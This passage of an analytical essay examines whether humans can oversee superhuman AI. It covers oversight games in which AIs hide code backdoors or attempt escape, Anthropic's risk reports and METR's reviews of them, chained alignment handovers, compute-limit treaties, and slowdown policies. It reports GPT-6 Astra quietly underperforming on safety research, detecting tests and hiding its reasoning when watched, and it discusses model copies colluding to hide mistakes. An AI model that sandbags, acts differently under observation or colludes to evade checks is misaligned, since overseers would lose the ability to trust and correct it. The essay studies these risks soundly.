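Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested the less friendly case. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop an opponent, the "Houdini":

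- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a computer program, and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months, while a second AI tries to prevent it and a third narrates.

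The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is H and the Guard's is G, the Guard wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of games. An AI model's rating in a particular game is separate from its general rating, which the researchers took from a public leaderboard. They assume the game rating stays flat until the general rating reaches a minimum, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn. The slope can differ between the two roles, so a general gap of 400 points can become a larger or smaller gap in the game.

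| Game | Success of oversight at a general gap of 400 points | Role that benefits more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

These results are poor, especially since they assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers. Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

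The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers had told the models to be deceptive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Smarter models produced more backdoors that worked, but didn't hide them any better. In Wargames, the escapes took place in a game, which is very different from a real escape. The narrator also kept reusing the same ideas, and a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

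The differences between the games are more informative. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent and gains more from becoming smarter. Computer-checked mathematics is close to ideal. Finding out what an AI would do if it thought nobody was watching favours the overseer much less.

### What METR could confirm about today's models

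Anthropic's assessments of its own models show how far oversight has progressed outside games. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

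Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. It also claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because the company hasn't found it in earlier models. The report acknowledges that this assessment could be wrong if the models hide more or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they get larger.

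METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

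The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They agreed because the system's capability was limited, and that reason matters more than the agreement itself, since limited capability is the one source of safety that a superhuman system would lack by definition. This is strong evidence that alignment is unsolved so far, but little evidence about whether people could solve it, with or without AI help.

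### Aligning stronger AI step by step

People might be able to oversee a superhuman system indirectly, by building a bounded AI that they had good reason to trust and using it to help align a somewhat stronger one, which would help align the next, and so on. Human-like systems such as Cognitive Emulation are obvious candidates for the first overseer, because people could check their reasoning and then run enough copies to inspect far more work than any human team could.

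Every handover has to succeed, so small risks add up. With five handovers that each have a 95% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77,

or about 77%. For a 99% chance overall, each handover would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

The multiplication is exact if 95% is the chance that a handover succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If 95% is only each handover's success rate on its own, the chain's success rate also depends on how the failures are related. The chain succeeds 95% of the time if a single shared flaw causes all the failures, because the handovers then succeed or fail together, and 75% of the time if the failures never coincide.

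So dependence between the handovers can help, but it does harm when errors build up. For example, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might pass on a slightly worse one, while each new system is also harder to check than the last. If reliability fell from 95% to 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% over the five handovers, the chain would succeed 44% of the time.

Shared flaws also make additional checkers less useful. Suppose three AIs check each new system and each misses 20% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of those problems will get past all three, but if they are copies of one model, the figure could be close to 20%. This is a version of Rost's worry about checks that seem separate but rely on the same ability.

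Engels and colleagues' model helps explain when a chain is worth having. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, the handovers divide this gap into equal steps, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the oversight task for both sides. The chance that the whole chain succeeds then depends on how often an overseer would beat an equally capable opponent:

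| Success against an equal | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 91% | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 99% | 24% | 72% | 86% |

Smaller steps help a lot if checking is much easier than cheating, but they make no difference, or make things worse, if an overseer wins only half the time against a system as capable as itself. Each of the five handovers in the bottom row is about 97% reliable, so a figure like 95% isn't absurd, but it requires a task on which the overseer starts with a huge advantage. Engels and colleagues warn that they tested single steps, and that real steps may affect one another in ways the model leaves out.

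The least reliable handover could easily be the one from a human-like system to a non-human one. Developers might measure 95% reliability among systems that all think much as people do, but that figure may not apply to a new design, particularly since alien motives are hard to predict in unfamiliar situations, as Carlsmith points out. The human-like overseer would also share many of the limits of human understanding. Conitzer hopes that AI that is not yet superhuman could help with alignment, but expects it to know about as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence.

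### Whether AI can do alignment research

The plan also requires the overseers to help with research, because nobody yet knows how to do the later handovers. Most of the evidence concerns AI research in general. METR studied how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, thezvi reports. But AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

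METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. AI may therefore be taking over much of AI research before anyone has shown that it can do alignment research well.

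Alignment research is probably harder to hand over to AI than capabilities research. A developer can benchmark a new model to see whether it improved, but no comparable test shows whether a safety method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. Poor work by an AI might also go unnoticed, as happened when GPT-6 Astra quietly held back on tasks that looked like safety research. Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment assessment in its August report. This is a sensible extra check, but Claude may share the blind spots of the models being assessed because they belong to the same family.

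If AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, each handover will come sooner and with less preparation. Engels and colleagues calculate how long people could expect to keep control if stronger systems kept arriving and any failed handover meant losing it for good. When each handover has a probability p of failing and they come τ months apart, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

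τ × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p) months.

At a 5% failure rate, this takes 13.5 handovers, which is 6.8 years if they come every six months and 3.4 years if they come every three. To get back to 6.8 years at the faster pace, developers would have to halve the failure rate to about 2.5%, with half as long to prepare for each handover.

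## Choosing a policy if people alone cannot

If people can't align superhuman systems on their own, governments and companies can prohibit such systems, slow their development, permit only bounded or narrow AI, rely on AI to help with alignment, or make people more capable first. Whether the two objections to human-like designs hold matters for each choice, because it affects what a safety rule would prevent and how much capability it would sacrifice.

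If the strong objection is true, a law that allowed only human-like designs would also keep AI below the superhuman level, whether or not anyone intended that. If it is false, companies could obey the law and still build superhuman systems. The weak objection affects how many companies would obey. The more capability a company could gain by cheating, the harder inspectors would have to work.

### The case for an international ban

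Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict some research. The limits might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a long record of success.

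The treaty measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors check that it uses only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Under these limits, no company could legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

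Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could train a model without the required approval, but couldn't easily exceed the main limit.

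Tracking chips isn't enough, because better algorithms need less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in just over four years and need no approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think such checks are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

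The treaty would fail if someone invented a kind of AI that needed far less computing power than today's, and a human-like design could be that kind. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software. At that rate, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. An AI that learned as efficiently as a brain could therefore become an expert without breaking the treaty's main limit. Governments that wanted a ban would have good reason to restrict research on brain-like learning, even though some safety researchers consider it promising. Cognitive Emulation would be easier to permit because its parts are readable and its models are limited.

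A ban could fail if a country left the treaty and used existing chips to build dangerous AI before others could stop it. It could also fail through a secret project. Missing chips, unexplained power use or experts who suddenly stopped publishing might reveal the project, but if inspectors missed these signs, other countries might not learn of it until it had produced a superintelligence.

### Replies to the ban

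Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no leader who understood the danger would want to cheat, because the winner of the race would die too. They concede that a reckless country might try if its leaders thought they had a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they say the evidence doesn't support such odds.

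However, Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, not far from those odds, and argue that even this is unacceptable. That risk may well be reason enough to sign a treaty. But a government that believes in a 10% risk has far more reason to cheat than one that expects certain death, so the treaty can't rely on fear alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement may require military force, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so a strike by one on the other's data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

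Persuasion may matter more than force. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries. In one version, both would rather pause, but each fears the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The model suggests the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

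Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a good answer if one company is likely to pull far ahead, but a weaker one if many companies are likely to stay close together.

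### Aguirre's limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

A less drastic policy would permit powerful AI but limit how many dangerous properties one system can combine. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, names three. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It has strong generality if it can do many things that nobody specifically trained it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. People have all three properties, so an AI with all three could replace them.

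The rules become stricter with each property. Many of them require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough:

| The system has | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Perhaps a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
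| All three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| More computing power than the limits allow | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limits in the last row are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running the system. Aguirre intends them to prevent superintelligence and relies on the other rules to deal with human-level AI. If a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, the compute used to train both counts towards the total, so the company can't avoid the limit this way.

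Aguirre's training limit is 1,000 times the one in the proposed treaty. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would make up that difference in a little over six years. By Carlsmith's estimate, the running limit also allows a single system the computing power of 100,000 human brains. If a design used that power as efficiently as people do, the limits might not stop it from being superhuman. Aguirre expects that regulators may have to lower the limits, and that computing power could eventually become a poor guide to risk.

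New regulation takes years, so Aguirre would first change who pays for accidents. A company whose system had all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if the company had been careful, and executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Companies could return to ordinary liability by showing their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing power. This would encourage caution about harms a company could survive and pay for. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for the largest risks, because a lawsuit is no use after a catastrophe.

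Human-likeness doesn't count in a system's favour under these rules. A version of Cognitive Emulation that was general and as skilled as an expert, but needed a person to approve each step, would have two of the three properties, and removing the person would add the third, autonomy. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a general and highly capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A sensible inspector would therefore try to turn a supposedly passive system into an agent before approving it. Without this check, users would probably do so soon after release, and the policy would have failed.

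The policy would also have been easier to adopt in early 2025. The leading agents can now do long tasks with little supervision, so they arguably already have all three properties. Regulators would have to restrict products that people use every day, and Aguirre warns that withdrawing a system is extremely difficult once it has spread.

The compute limits do help with the weak objection, because if the gap between human-like and unrestricted designs grows with resources, limiting resources also limits the gap. Aguirre hopes the limits will make it more practical to build AI from parts that people can understand, which takes more engineering work than training one huge network.

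### Controlling AI by limiting its role

Two other designs are meant to keep an AI controllable without making it think like a person. They would suit someone who accepts the strong objection but still wants some superhuman abilities.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes dividing the work of a general AI among many specialised services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. To help plan a bridge, one service could propose designs while others looked for structural faults and estimated costs. Engineers would then choose a design and ask for the next stage. Services could also develop new services, so the collection might become superhuman without any single system in it pursuing long-term goals of its own.

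For this to work, the services that check designs must be independent of the one that produces them. Copies of one model would not be independent, and they might help one another hide mistakes. Customers may prefer an agent that manages the whole project to a set of services they have to coordinate themselves. Regulators could test each service fairly easily, but they would also have to look for combinations that act as one agent.

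Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different limit in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events but have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by combining the predictions of all the plausible theories. The system could then judge whether another AI's proposed action was too dangerous. For example, suppose it considers three theories:

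| Theory | Probability that it is true | Risk of serious harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 30% |

The overall risk is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.032, or 3.2%. A guard that blocked anything riskier than 1% would stop the action, even though it is harmless under the most likely theory.

Such a system could be superhuman and think in ways no person could follow. Control would depend on the system having no goals and giving accurate probabilities, so testers would check both. The probabilities are easy to check for common events but hard for catastrophes that have never happened. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. A bounded design still needs rules about how people use it.

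### How much a slowdown would achieve

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats holding back capabilities as one of three requirements for developing AI safely, alongside progress on safety and good evaluation of risks. The case for a slowdown depends on alignment being possible but needing more time. A slowdown is particularly useful if the weak objection is true and the strong one is false, because human-like designs could then eventually become superhuman but would lose a race.

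In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

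Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates of these effects by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep observing them as AI takes over more of the research:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
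| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic can continue its other research during the six weeks and use it to improve the model it trains in January. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic even if it makes little difference to the world.

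Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check that the delay happened, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But Anthropic's October securities filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, makes the broader criticism that Anthropic hopes its good practices will spread to competitors while it races them to superintelligence.

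Voluntary restraint is fragile. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes rules that auditors could enforce from inside the companies. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving about 5% for making AI more capable. Because the research is published, auditors wouldn't have to decide whether it really counted as safety. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would be sharing its discoveries with its rivals. Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models they had finished training at least nine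 months earlier.

The most ambitious option would limit each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps to 1% a month. Even at that limit, three companies would have a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months, if their risks were independent. But the rule would reward companies for agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of a human-like design. It would also depend on outside assessors, whose estimates companies would constantly try to influence.

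How long the United States could slow down depends on China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down instead of stopping, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. The United States might therefore keep much of its lead if it slowed down, though it would eventually lose that lead if it stopped completely.

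Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement. His group's Plan A includes a pause of a couple of years by the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's political optimism to a fairy tale. A failed slowdown would at least be easier to detect than a secret breach of a ban, because auditors could see test scores still rising at the old rate, unless companies trained their models to do badly on the tests.

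### Relying on AI help

Developers could instead use AI systems they trust to help align stronger ones. AI companies would do most of the work, and outside evaluators with access to their models and records would check each step. If human-like designs lose a lot of capability, the first trusted systems will be further behind the ones they supervise. If superhuman intelligence needs a non-human design, a human-like system will also have to help align a non-human one in at least one step.

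Aguirre compares the plan to a fern that persuades a six-year-old to look after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will help the fern only as much as its leaders already care about ferns. The comparison is a little unfair, because an AI overseer could retrain its successor and inspect the successor's internal representations, while the child can only write instructions. But it shows why each generation's satisfaction with the next isn't enough evidence that the original aim has survived.

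Scher and colleagues argue that early AI systems may not be capable enough to solve alignment, while systems that are capable enough may be too dangerous to use. A level in between might be both useful and safe, but they don't think anyone should be confident of finding it. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

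An AI helper could do poor safety research without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did, so failure may be hard to see. Developers could catch some failures by giving the helper problems whose answers they already know.

### Making people more capable first

If people today can't align a superhuman system, more capable people might. Making people more capable wouldn't depend on either objection, but it would take a long time. A child conceived in 2027 with genes chosen or edited for higher intelligence would turn 25 in 2052. Drugs or brain implants for adults could work sooner, but no known treatment makes a healthy adult dramatically better at research.

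Brain emulation is also a distant prospect. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show everything an emulation would need to run. If researchers succeeded, a few emulated scientists running at high speed could do decades of alignment work in a year. But they would also be a powerful human-like AI that people would have to control.

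Medical regulators and research funders would lead this effort and could check progress with ordinary trials. Failure would be easy to recognise, because the treatments wouldn't work or a superhuman system would arrive first. The plan therefore needs a ban or a very long slowdown to give it time. Genetic enhancement would also conflict with one argument for a ban. Aguirre cites the world's restraint on bioengineering humans as evidence that people can choose not to develop a technology, and enhancement would give up some of that restraint.

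### What governments had proposed by December 2026

No major government has adopted a ban. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
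- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is serving good purposes and staying out of the wrong hands.

These aims fit a slowdown, bounded AI or AI help equally well, and they set no limit on computing power or capability. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027 but admits that the world can't wait that long to act. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold in the year before the summit.

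A week earlier, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). American support for either plan looks doubtful, since President Trump has claimed that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

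### Why a rule about architecture is hard to check

Any government that wanted human-like AI would have to decide whether to require it by law. Limits on computing power are much easier to enforce than such a requirement, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and large clusters use a lot of electricity (about 70 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, even without cooling). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that inspectors can check a limit on the chips a country owns just by asking the country to declare them and then searching for large undeclared clusters.

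Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that companies can spread one training run across several small sites, and that better algorithms keep making small sites more useful.

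Testers need access to a model to measure its capabilities, but they don't need to know how it works. The main difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect tests about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

Inspectors would have to see a model's design to enforce a rule about architecture, and that design is one of a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic has suggested that it would generally try to share such information with outside evaluators if it were highly relevant to a risk assessment. But it also warns of a high risk of accidental leaks, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

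Inspectors could check some features of a design fairly precisely. For example, they could calculate how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose whether copies of a model can communicate in ways that people can't read. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could automatically block forbidden training methods if the chip can detect them.

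A company would still have a reason to resist such a rule if unreadable reasoning were cheaper. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a voluntary agreement between companies may be enough if readability costs little, but that governments may need laws or treaties if it costs a lot.

"Human-like" is much harder to define than "readable", because a system can behave like people without reasoning like them. Its design may not even show whether it is human-like. An inspector who saw only the designs couldn't tell Maia-3, which plays chess like people, from the network that Monroe and colleagues trained to win.

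The draft treaty avoids this problem by having inspectors check each monitored training run against a list of approved methods, so they don't have to decide whether a method is human-like. But a new, safer design would have to wait for approval like any other. For most purposes, a government would do better to limit computing power and tested capability, and let developers use evidence of human-like reasoning in their safety cases. The burden of proof would then be on developers to show that their systems reason like humans, not on inspectors to show that they don't.

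### Which beliefs favour which response

The choice depends most on whether AI help is likely enough to work to justify the risk. If it is, the best policy makes the AI helpers trustworthy and gives them time. If it isn't, somebody has to stop superhuman systems from being built, and the two objections determine which designs a ban must cover. A ban would also allow time to make people more capable, but if alignment is impossible in principle, the ban would have to be permanent. Someone who thinks countries can't enforce a ban should favour the longest slowdown they can enforce.

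| Is AI help likely to work? | Can human-like designs become superhuman? | How much capability do they lose? | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Little | Rely on AI help, with human-like systems at every step |
| Yes | Yes | A lot | Slow everyone down so that human-like designs can compete, then rely on AI help |
| Yes | No | Little | Start with human-like helpers, and slow down before the change to a non-human design |
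| Yes | No | A lot | Slow down, and use narrow services or a Scientist AI as helpers |
| No | Yes | Little | Permit human-like systems, but limit their ability, speed and number of copies |
| No | Yes | A lot | Ban superintelligence of every design, and restrict research on brain-like learning |
| No | No | Little | Permit human-like systems, and limit the computing power and tested capability of all others |
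| No | No | A lot | Ban superintelligence, and permit narrow tools and human-like research |
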